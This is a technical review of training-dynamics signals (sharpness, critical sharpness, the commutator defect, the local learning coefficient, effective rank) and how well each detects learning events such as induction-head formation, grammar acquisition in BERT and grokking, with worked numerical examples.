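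Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training usually reaches this limit without breaking down. They trained networks by gradient descent on all the training data at once. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising, apart from brief dips. They call this tendency progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228.

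At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness of a smaller network climbed to 200, which is 2 divided by the learning rate. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training recovered, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

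A small enough learning rate would avoid the edge, but training would take many more steps. The image classifier would have needed at least 16,622 steps to reach 99 percent accuracy at a stable learning rate, compared with the 329 it took at a learning rate of 0.16.

Cohen and colleagues did not know why networks sharpen. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains how training avoids diverging at the edge of stability, but it assumes progressive sharpening and does not explain its cause.

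### Why a change in sharpness may not be a learning event

Once a network reaches the edge, the learning rate largely determines its sharpness. Cohen and colleagues showed this by cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 of a run, without changing the data or the task. The sharpness had been level at about 200. It immediately started rising and stopped only when the network was back at the edge, now at about 300.

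Practical schedules change the learning rate during training. Kalra and colleagues trained transformers with about 100 million weights on web text. The sharpness fell while they raised the learning rate at the start, stayed at the threshold while they held it constant, and rose while they lowered it at the end.

They trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, so the relevant quantity is the sharpness after the same rescaling. Its threshold is

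(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of the weight decay and β₁ controls how long the optimiser remembers past gradients. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 38,000. Weight decay accounts for only about 2 of that, so the learning rate and β₁ matter far more.

Multiplying the sharpness by the learning rate removes part of the schedule's effect. For plain gradient descent, the product is about 2 at the edge of stability. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, it would drop to 1.33 when the learning rate is cut and then return to 2, so the long rise in sharpness would appear as a brief dip. But because the product always returns to 2, it can reveal little about learning events. A change that would otherwise have made the landscape sharper may not show up, because training at the edge of stability limits the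 sharpness.

Training on small batches makes the threshold less exact. Cohen and colleagues report that the sharpness then need not settle at a fixed value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both tend to keep it lower. Changing the batch size partway through a run is therefore another possible cause of false alarms.

Sharpness can also fall simply because the network assigns higher probability to answers it already gets right. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models and classifiers, sharpness typically drops near the end of a run. For a yes-or-no prediction, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This curvature falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

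Sharpness has also proved a poor predictor of whether a network can keep learning. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) trained small networks on a sequence of tasks. Sharpness rose in two networks that differed in the slope of their activation function, but only one became unable to learn new tasks. Fluctuations in sharpness were more informative, growing before accuracy collapsed in a network with weight decay. Baveja and colleagues estimated sharpness at every step with a single Hessian-vector product, which is feasible for a network of that size.

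### Critical sharpness

Critical sharpness replaces the Hessian with a direct trial. Given the update direction Δθ that the optimiser has chosen, Kalra and colleagues look for the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest η at which

L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ).

The critical sharpness is 2/η_c. They find η_c with two searches:

1. **Doubling search.** Try a first guess. If the loss falls, keep doubling the step size until the loss is above its starting value. If the loss rises, keep halving until it is below. The critical value lies between the last two step sizes.
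2. **Binary search.** Try the midpoint of this interval and keep the half that contains the critical value. Stop when the two ends differ by no more than about 6 percent, and take their average.

Suppose the weights in the two-weight example are at x = 0.05 and y = 1. The loss is 0.525 and the gradient is (1, 1), which serves as the update direction. With a first guess of 0.1, the search goes as follows.

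| Step size tried | Loss | Critical step size lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.430 | above 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.545 | between 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.461 | between 0.15 and 0.2 |
| 0.175 | 0.497 | between 0.175 and 0.2 |
| 0.1875 | 0.519 | between 0.1875 and 0.2 |

The midpoint of the final interval is 0.194, so the critical sharpness is about 10.3. The search took five forward passes. In a real run, each search starts from the previous answer, so it usually needs only one or two doublings or halvings, and five or six passes in total. A training step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so one measurement takes roughly as much arithmetic as two training steps. Kalra and colleagues cap the doubling search at 40 tries, in case the landscape changes drastically between measurements.

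The Hessian sharpness of this landscape is 20, about twice the critical sharpness. The reason is that critical sharpness depends on the curvature along the update. If the loss is close to quadratic, it approximately equals

ΔθᵀHΔθ / Δθᵀg.

For plain gradient descent, this is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. The gradient (1, 1) has equal components along x and y, so the average is (20 + 1)/2, or 10.5. The search gave a slightly lower figure because it stopped early. At the point (0, 1), the gradient has no component along x, so the critical sharpness would be 1, even though the Hessian is the same.

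Critical sharpness can therefore jump because the gradient has turned towards a sharp direction that already existed. Kalra and colleagues saw such a jump in image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step. The Hessian sharpness rose gradually from early in training, while the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then climbed abruptly to the threshold. Someone who measured only critical sharpness might have concluded that a learning event occurred at that moment. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually from the start.

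In the 100-million-weight transformers, critical sharpness followed the rescaled Hessian sharpness through all three phases of the schedule, though it stayed somewhat lower. Critical sharpness is therefore a good substitute for Hessian sharpness when studying stability, and it depends on the learning rate in the same way.

Measuring curvature at saved checkpoints takes more work, because Adam's update direction depends on running averages that are missing from many published checkpoints. For OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, Kalra and colleagues rebuilt these averages by processing 100 batches without changing the weights, then averaged the measurement over the next 100. Sharpness rose through most of training. Their batches were about 60 times smaller than the original ones, which changes the threshold, so this trend is more reliable than the level of sharpness.

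### The commutator defect

The commutator defect also avoids the Hessian, but it compares two batches of data. From the current weights θ₀, Xu takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B:

θ_AB = θ₀ − ηg_A(θ₀) − ηg_B(θ₀ − ηg_A(θ₀)).

Returning to θ₀ and taking the steps in the opposite order gives θ_BA. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps from θ₀:

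𝒟 = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖).

Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0. Batch A has the loss (w − 1)² and batch B has (w + 1)², so training on A moves the weight towards 1 and training on B moves it towards −1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a step on A moves the weight to 0.2, and a step on B then moves it to −0.04. In the opposite order, the weight moves to −0.2 and then to 0.04. The end points are 0.08 apart and each first step has length 0.2, so the defect is 0.08/(0.2 × 0.2) = 2.

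For small steps, the difference between the end points is approximately η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H_A and H_B are the Hessians for the two batches. Each order requires two gradients, so one measurement takes four forward-backward passes. Because batches vary, Xu repeats the measurement with five random pairs and reports the median; Xu's earlier study of modular arithmetic used nine pairs. Five pairs need 20 passes, so measuring every 100 training steps adds about 20 percent to the computation if the batches are the same size as in training, and measuring every 500 steps adds about 4 percent.

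Xu describes the defect as a probe of curvature, but the formula shows that it also depends on two other things. The first is how much the batches differ. If A and B were identical, the two terms would cancel and the defect would be zero, however sharply the landscape curved.

The defect also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose the two batch losses in the example become (w − 0.1)² and (w + 0.1)². Their curvature is still 2, but both gradients at w = 0 are ten times smaller. The distance between the end points is also ten times smaller, while the product of the step lengths is a hundred times smaller, so the defect rises from 2 to 20.

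This matters because gradients often shrink once a network has fitted its training data, which is when one is waiting for it to generalise. Xu dates the start of a climb to the first step at which the median defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In the example, a slightly larger fall in the gradients would have met both conditions. It would be sensible to plot the gradient norms, and the distance between end points before the division, next to the defect, so that readers can recognise a rise in the ratio alone.

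Xu trained the networks with AdamW, whereas the defect calculation uses plain gradient steps of a fixed size, usually 0.001. One advantage of the fixed size is that cutting the training learning rate does not directly change the calculation. The cut can still change the defect by moving the weights to a different part of the landscape.

### The local learning coefficient

Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises. The LLC describes how quickly the room for good solutions shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Let w* be a local minimum and V(ε) the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the simplest case, for small ε,

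V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. The general formula, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from earlier work by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, also has a power of log(1/ε).

With a single weight w and the loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. If the loss does not depend on the weight, the interval does not shrink and the LLC is 0.

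When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions to the LLC add up, so the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A network with D weights and an ordinary quadratic minimum has an LLC of D/2. Directions in which the loss is flatter than a quadratic are called degenerate, and each one lowers the LLC below D/2.

The loss 100w² also has an LLC of 1/2, although its curvature is 100 times that of w². The LLC therefore does not measure curvature in the usual sense. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. For example, doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights does not change the head's behaviour or the LLC, but it can change the Hessian sharpness.

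### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander at random near w* and measure how much the loss rises on average. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ[average L(w) − L(w*)],

where n is the number of training examples and β is usually 1/log n. The sampler favours weights with low loss, drawing them with a probability proportional to

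exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²].

The second term acts like a spring of strength γ that keeps the weights near w*. For a single weight with loss aw² and no spring, the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For aw⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. Neither result depends on a, because a larger a makes the loss rise faster but also keeps the weight closer to the minimum, and the two effects cancel.

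The sampler resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a batch, pulls them back towards w* and adds a random shift. The main settings are the step size, the strength of the pull towards w*, the value of nβ, and the number and length of the sampling runs, or chains.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, report that the estimate explodes if the gradient term is too large, and that the chain ends before the estimate settles if the steps are too small. If the spring is too weak, the weights move to a better solution elsewhere. Settings that work at the final checkpoint can also fail at earlier ones.

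They also found it better to replace n with the batch size m in the formula for nβ, because the standard choice required very small steps and long chains. n/log n is about 72,000 for a million examples, while m/log m is about 22 for their language model's batches of 100, so the sampler moved much further from w*. Estimates made with different settings can therefore differ in size for reasons unrelated to the network. Step size, one of these settings, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025).

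Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where the true values are known from theory, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Such checks are rarely possible for other models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for the exact value for any polynomial in two variables, which could supply more test cases. It also notes that no theory guarantees that the sampler converges. For ordinary networks, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models measured in the same way.

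Even in a fair comparison, differences in the LLC can reflect the training settings. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC in an image classifier. They compared separate runs, so their results don't show what happens when a setting changes during training, but the finding is a reason to also record the schedule alongside the LLC.

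This method requires far more computation than critical sharpness or the commutator defect. For a language model with only 3 million weights, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, or 4,000 gradient calculations. Processing all the checkpoints took about 200 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. With fewer chains, they reduced this to about 2 hours per training run on Google's TPU chips.

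### Using the LLC before training has finished

The LLC is defined only when w* is a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is normally not at a minimum. The sampler can then move to nearby points with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative, even though a true LLC is never negative.

A stronger spring (larger γ) reduces the problem. If the loss changes linearly with slope s along one direction, the sampled weights settle around a point nβs/γ downhill from w*, and this direction contributes −(nβs)²/γ to the estimate. With nβ = 20 and s = 0.5, the contribution is −1 for γ = 100 and −0.1 for γ = 1,000.

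But the spring also distorts the directions that do have a minimum. For a direction with curvature a, the expected contribution becomes

½ × nβa/(nβa + γ).

This is close to the correct value of 1/2 only when nβa is much larger than γ. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, it is 0.48 for a curvature of 100 but 0.08 for a curvature of 1. A strong spring therefore makes the estimate depend on curvature, and a direction with small but nonzero curvature can look degenerate.

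Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough spring, and they cite earlier work on small networks that also gave sensible results away from minima. They call the theoretical explanation an open problem, but suggest that the estimator may measure the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a resting point. Until there is an explanation, the mid-training curve is best treated as an empirical signal whose usefulness depends on how well it matches independently measured changes.

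### Comparing the LLC with the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues compared the local learning coefficient (LLC) with Hessian statistics on a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned in-context linear regression. They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, which divided the run into five stages. Most of these stages coincided with changes in structure or behaviour. They then calculated the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues) on a batch of 1,024 examples. These two statistics showed only one of the four boundaries.

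The LLC and the Hessian statistics sometimes moved in opposite directions. Both rose early in the second stage, but from about step 20,000 the Hessian statistics fell while the LLC continued to rise. Both fell early in the third stage, until the Hessian statistics began to rise at about step 120,000.

The shape of the loss along degenerate directions can change without altering the Hessian. For example, w⁴ and a loss that ignores w both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 0. Similarly, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

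Large eigenvalues can also hide changes in many small ones. Suppose a network has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and a thousand of 0.01. If the thousand small eigenvalues fell to zero because the loss no longer depended on those directions, the true LLC would drop by 500. The trace would fall by only 10, the same as if the largest eigenvalue had fallen by 1 percent, and the largest eigenvalue itself would not change.

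The four-to-one score is biased toward the LLC because Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to define the boundaries. A fairer test would start from changes in behaviour and check which measure can be used to date them more accurately. Still, the Hessian statistics missed at least one of the two boundaries that were clearly visible in the loss curve.

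## Evidence from the emergence of in-context learning in small transformers

Researchers can test these signals on models where they already know when learning events occurred. In-context learning in small language models is the most thoroughly studied example. It develops early in training, and in the smallest models researchers know which attention heads produce it.

### How induction heads work

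Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the model has to predict the next word. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each word to the word after it. The vector for "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the second "cat" and attends to the position whose vector records a preceding "cat". That position is "sat".
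3. The induction head copies "sat", which makes it more likely as the next word.

A standard model with one layer can't do this, because the second step needs the result of the first. The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues look for induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that only the repetition can help it predict the next token. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability. The strength of this attention is the head's prefix-matching score.

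"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines its in-context learning score as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a lower score means more in-context learning. The final score of about −0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Before the window from 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, predictions largely stopped improving after the 50th token of a text, but after the window they kept improving further into the text. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but this change doesn't depend on them.

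Individual predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the window, so the training settings are an unlikely explanation.

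After the window, the score stayed level while predictions at the 50th token kept improving. Predictions later in the context must have improved too to keep the same margin, and this may have required new mechanisms.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task and a modified transformer. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it. They also proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found that only three of these dimensions account for the emergence of the head. A change in so few dimensions could easily be undetectable in the norm of the whole model's weights.

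### Effective rank and subspace distance in models with one to four layers

Mainali and Teixeira tested two of their signals, marginalised effective rank and subspace distance, on attention-only transformers with one to four layers. These models were similar to those of Olsson and colleagues, and they have softmax attention but lack the other processing layers of a standard transformer. For each model, Mainali and Teixeira plotted both signals over training and highlighted the period when in-context learning emerged.

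In the models with two or more layers, effective rank dipped before or during the highlighted period, most clearly in the QK matrices. The marginalised curves had several successive minima, as the solved model predicts when a network learns its components in turn. In the one-layer model, which doesn't develop in-context learning, the effective rank of the OV matrices rose steadily. Subspace distance fell and levelled off relatively early, often before or during the period when in-context learning emerged, especially in the deeper models.

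These results fit the theory, but the test was lenient. Mainali and Teixeira knew when in-context learning emerged and compared the curves with that period by eye. They set no rule for what counts as a dip, gave no lead times and did not tally dips unrelated to in-context learning. With several curves and several minima in each, some matches are likely by chance. For example, if a curve has four minima at random places, and any minimum within a period covering 30 percent of the plot counts as a match, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent.

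The contrast with the one-layer model is the most persuasive part of the evidence, but it depends on a single model that differs from the others in more than its lack of induction heads. Mainali and Teixeira suggest that its steadily rising rank reflects undifferentiated learning or the fitting of noise. But Hoogland and colleagues found that a similar one-layer model does learn in stages, first predicting common pairs of tokens and then longer phrases. If the same happened in Mainali and Teixeira's model, effective rank did not detect the change between stages. Mainali and Teixeira's theory does not predict the contrast, since the model they solved also has only one layer, yet its effective rank dips.

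Olsson and colleagues' altered models would allow a stricter test of whether the dips in effective rank reflect the formation of induction heads. Each head in these models can blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which performs the function of a previous-token head. In-context learning emerged earlier in the altered models with two or more layers. If the dips do reflect the formation of induction heads, they should also come earlier in those models, and a dip should appear in the altered one-layer model.

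### Stages in the local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues started with the LLC and then looked for changes in the model. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights for 50,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, and estimated the LLC throughout. They kept the learning rate constant, so changes in the LLC can't come from a learning-rate schedule.

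Their rule places a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levels off:

1. Smooth the LLC curve lightly.
2. Calculate its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero.
4. Where the curve nearly levels off and then continues in the same direction, mark a boundary if the slope is closest to zero at that point and below a chosen tolerance.

The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the tolerance and, for the fourth step only, the time axis. The slope in logarithmic time is t times the slope in linear time, so both are zero at the same steps, but a curve can meet the tolerance on one axis and not on the other.

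The rule divided the run into five stages.

| Steps | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which. |
| 900 to 6,500 | It starts using the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four tokens. |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two heads in the first layer begin to act as previous-token heads. The LLC falls. |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two heads in the second layer become induction heads, and in-context learning emerges. |
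| 17,000 to 50,000 | They found no significant change. |

The first boundary closely matches the changes in behaviour. Near step 900, the model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible prediction from the current token alone. Removing positional information had almost no effect on the loss before then, but increased it from that point on. The one-layer model changed in the same ways at the same step, which was also a stage boundary in its LLC curve.

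Other matches are looser. The stages cover the entire run, so any change must overlap at least one of them. Whether a change begins or ends at a boundary is more informative, and some changes do neither. The previous-token heads, for example, kept developing through the third and fourth stages. Hoogland and colleagues also searched for changes after finding the boundaries, which made matches easier to find. However, they took several measures, including the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores, from Olsson and colleagues, which limited their freedom to choose measures that fit the boundaries.

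The LLC began to fall about 2,000 steps before the induction heads started to form, so it might have been useful as an early sign. But the one-layer model's LLC also fell, between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in its loss, and that model can't form induction heads. A falling LLC is therefore not a reliable sign that in-context learning is about to emerge, although it may precede other changes. Anyone monitoring the LLC during training would also detect the plateau late, because they could identify it only after the curve had turned.

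The first four stages appeared in all five runs, which used different random initializations and batch orders. In three runs the rule split the last stage, but the LLC estimates were noisy by then and the researchers drew no conclusions from the extra boundaries. All five runs used the same architecture and training text, so they are weak evidence about other models. Each step processed about 100,000 tokens, so induction heads formed between roughly 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens into training, well before Olsson and colleagues' window.

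### A second model learns regression

Hoogland and colleagues applied the same rule to the small regression transformer they used to compare the LLC with Hessian statistics. Unlike Mainali and Teixeira's solved model, this transformer had two layers, softmax attention and non-linear processing layers. Each prompt contained up to eight examples with four-dimensional inputs. The five stages were as follows.

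| Steps | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | The model learns to predict values near zero, the best guess if it ignores the examples. |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | In-context learning emerges. |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | The model gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its last normalisation layer shrink to zero. |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | The shrinking spreads to earlier normalisation layers. |
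| 320,000 to 500,000 | They found no significant change. |

The third stage matters most for monitoring because the model became less reliable on unusual prompts while it continued to improve on typical ones. Someone watching only the average loss would not have noticed this decline. The boundary at step 40,000 would have been a reason to test the model more widely, but it would not have shown which test to run, and for some large inputs the deterioration only began around step 75,000.

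In-context learning emerged in two parts, mostly in the first half of the second stage. The model first got better at using the early examples in a prompt and temporarily worse at using the later ones. Its use of later examples stopped improving around step 23,000, while its use of early ones improved throughout training. The LLC rule placed no boundary between these changes.

All five regression runs went through the same five stages with little variation, but the learning rate in these runs rose until step 250,000 and then fell. Higher learning rates can lower the LLC, so the schedule could explain some of the fall in the LLC during the third and fourth stages. Hoogland and colleagues attribute part of that fall to the shrinking normalisation weights, because once a weight is zero, many of the weights that depend on it can change without affecting the output. They did not test this explanation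 by intervening in training.

### Following individual heads

An LLC curve for the whole model can merge separate events. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates the LLC for one head at a time, using the same sampler but letting only that head's weights move. The method can also measure how much a head's weights matter for another kind of text, such as computer code, by using that text in place of the training text.

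They applied this to the 16 heads of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model. The heads' curves began alike and then diverged. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head the researchers had identified separately: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads and heads that memorise common phrases. The algorithm had no information about what the heads did, so this is a stronger result than a match by eye.

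The two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart, although both fall within a single stage on the whole-model curve. Wang and colleagues found the gap in the refined LLC measured on code and checked it by disabling one head at a time, so that any remaining in-context learning had to come mainly from the other. With one head disabled, the in-context learning score fell at about the time the remaining head's LLC peaked.

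The refined LLC also helped Wang and colleagues find a previously unknown change, which they then confirmed with an intervention. They compared each head's LLC on ordinary text with its LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only simpler patterns. In the first-layer heads that memorise phrases, the LLC on generated text fell well below the LLC on ordinary text late in training, even though these heads still seemed to be memorising phrases. They suspected that these heads had begun to support heads in the second layer. To test this, they took a second-layer head that matches brackets and replaced its input from the first-layer heads with that input's average value. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the point in training they had predicted. However, they still needed to study the complete run in detail, and they trust the LLC estimates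 only to rank the heads, not to give exact values.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same model with a related measure called susceptibility. They randomly varied one head's weights and measured how the resulting changes in overall loss related to changes in the loss on a particular token. Each token therefore has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which they used to place it on a two-dimensional map. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that complete a repeated pair separated from the others, as one would expect from the formation of induction heads. The average susceptibilities for these tokens had started rising slowly near step 2,000. The maps also showed a group of tokens that follow long runs of spaces, which suggests that the model learns to count spaces, though the researchers do not yet know how. They found similar maps in four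 training runs, but caution that the mapping method can distort distances.

They also note that the composition scores of the heads that later formed the induction circuit had been rising since about step 2,000. A composition score measures how much of what one head writes is in directions that a later head reads. For the keys of the later head, it is

‖M W‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖),

where M is the later head's QK matrix and W is the earlier head's OV matrix. For two unrelated heads in this model, whose vectors have 256 entries, the score would be about 1/√256, or 0.06.

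This is the earliest sign of in-context learning in any of these experiments. It appears about 6,500 steps before the induction-head stage starts and can be computed from the current weights alone. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads began to work together in this way before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. But they knew which heads to examine because they knew what those heads eventually did. This model has 64 pairs of first- and second-layer heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has more than 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and many of their scores could rise without any new ability following.

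### Complexity measures when a model learns grammar

A larger model learning a different ability also changed in structure before it changed in behaviour. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* follows three training runs of BERT-Base, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in hidden words. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how well its attention heads linked words that are grammatically related. They also tested its grammar with pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher score.

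The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. Grammatical attention appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, and the scores on the sentence pairs jumped later in it, so the gap between them was at most about 10,000 steps. A rule that compares the 5,000 steps after a point with the 5,000 before it could not raise an alarm until at least half of that gap had passed. The loss curve alone would also have revealed this event.

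The intrinsic dimension of the model's internal vectors, an estimate of how many independent ways they vary, fell for most of training but rose between the two jumps. Another measure of complexity, an approximation of the Fisher information based on the squared length of the gradient, also rose sharply in that period. The norm of the weights curved upward when the grammar scores jumped. This is some evidence for norm curvature as a signal in an ordinary transformer, although the bend did not precede the change in behaviour. The learning rate was falling steadily at the time, so an abrupt change in the schedule can't explain the bend.

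The researchers penalised grammatical attention throughout training to test whether it was necessary. The jump in grammar scores disappeared, and accuracy after 100,000 steps was 67 percent instead of 74. However, among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar. The sudden appearance of grammatical attention can therefore help identify when the transition happens, but it doesn't predict how good the finished model will be.

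Penalising grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps did no harm, and slightly improved the loss for a while. The worst results came from lifting the penalty near step 6,000, when the penalised model was undergoing its own sudden change. Lifting it well before or after that change did less damage. Engineers might therefore use a reliable signal of learning events to avoid changing the training settings during one, as well as to decide when to test a model.

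## Evidence from delayed generalisation (grokking)

When a network groks, thousands of training steps can pass between fitting the training data and generalising to new data. This gap leaves time for a warning, but it also makes weak warnings look good, because anything that happens around memorisation comes long before generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 small transformers to add numbers modulo 97. Every network fitted its training data within 250 steps, and 29 of them reached 95 percent accuracy on unseen sums between steps 6,500 and 21,000. An alarm set to go off when training accuracy reached 99 percent would have preceded generalisation in all 29 runs, with at least 96 percent of the steps before generalisation still remaining. But it would also have gone off in the run that did not generalise, and it would not have distinguished a wait of 6,500 steps from one of 21,000.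 A useful signal has to be better than this alarm at predicting whether or when a network will generalise.

### Directions that settle late

Mainali and Teixeira measured subspace distance and effective rank in a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic. The subspace distance of the OV matrices stayed high long after the training loss had levelled off, then fell at about the same time as the test error. In their models of in-context learning, by contrast, the directions settled relatively early. They suggest that grokking happens because the network learns the right directions late and then quickly adjusts the sizes.

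The result comes from one model, with no intervention and no lead time. Some coincidence is also likely, because a network that has memorised its training data has different weights from one that has learned a general rule. Almost any comparison with the final weights will change when the network switches between these solutions. In the networks where Mehendale and Chopra compared directions, most of the settling came after generalisation had begun. Late settling is therefore better evidence that the OV matrices take part in the switch than that they trigger it.

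### Earlier explanations: hidden circuits and weight norm

Nanda and colleagues gave the first detailed account of what a grokking network learns, in 2023. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo a prime by treating each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network can do with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

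"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" divides training into three phases: memorisation, formation of a circuit that generalises, and a cleanup that removes the memorised answers. The circuit grows while test accuracy is still low, so a measure of its growth, which the paper calls a progress measure, can detect learning before test accuracy rises.

Researchers must know the circuit to build such a measure, and even then it can mislead. Mehendale and Chopra measured how closely the hidden units followed regular waves, as the clock method requires. This measure rose before generalisation, but it also rose in every network that never generalised.

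Another line of work attributes the delay to the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks generalise when their weight norm lies in a suitable range, and weight decay can slowly bring a network into that range. When Truong and colleagues held the norm constant, the delay grew exponentially with the norm, so networks that seemed unable to generalise had not been trained for long enough. A higher learning rate changed the delays slightly, but they still grew exponentially.

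However, a network can grok without its weight norm falling. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained an image classifier without weight decay, and it grokked while its norm rose. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network with a single hidden layer and no attention, and raising its weight decay from 0 to 0.1 delayed generalisation only from about step 12,700 to 13,400. The norm can influence when some networks grok, but a monitor that relied on a falling norm would miss others.

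### Effective rank falls after the event

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank of the weights that follow the attention layer fell most steeply about 900 steps after generalisation, whether that came at step 6,500 or step 21,000. The total fall was about 60 percent in networks that generalised and 15 to 23 percent in those that only memorised. Effective rank could therefore confirm that one of these networks had grokked, but did not predict it.

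They also tested whether a low rank causes grokking, by limiting the rank of one weight matrix throughout training. The usual method is to write the matrix as a product of two thinner ones, but this changes training even if the rank stays high, so they compared each limited matrix with a full-rank product. Limiting the weights after the attention layer to rank 32, 24 or 16 never made the model generalise earlier on average. Limiting the embedding, the table of vectors that represents the input numbers, stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising.

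In the single-hidden-layer network, effective rank fell from 115 to 105 between steps 20,000 and 100,000, when test accuracy was already 100 percent. The cause was a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that AdamW adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant set to 10⁻⁶, effective rank rose to 118 instead. Someone monitoring effective rank could have mistaken the effect of this optimiser setting for a change in what the network had learned.

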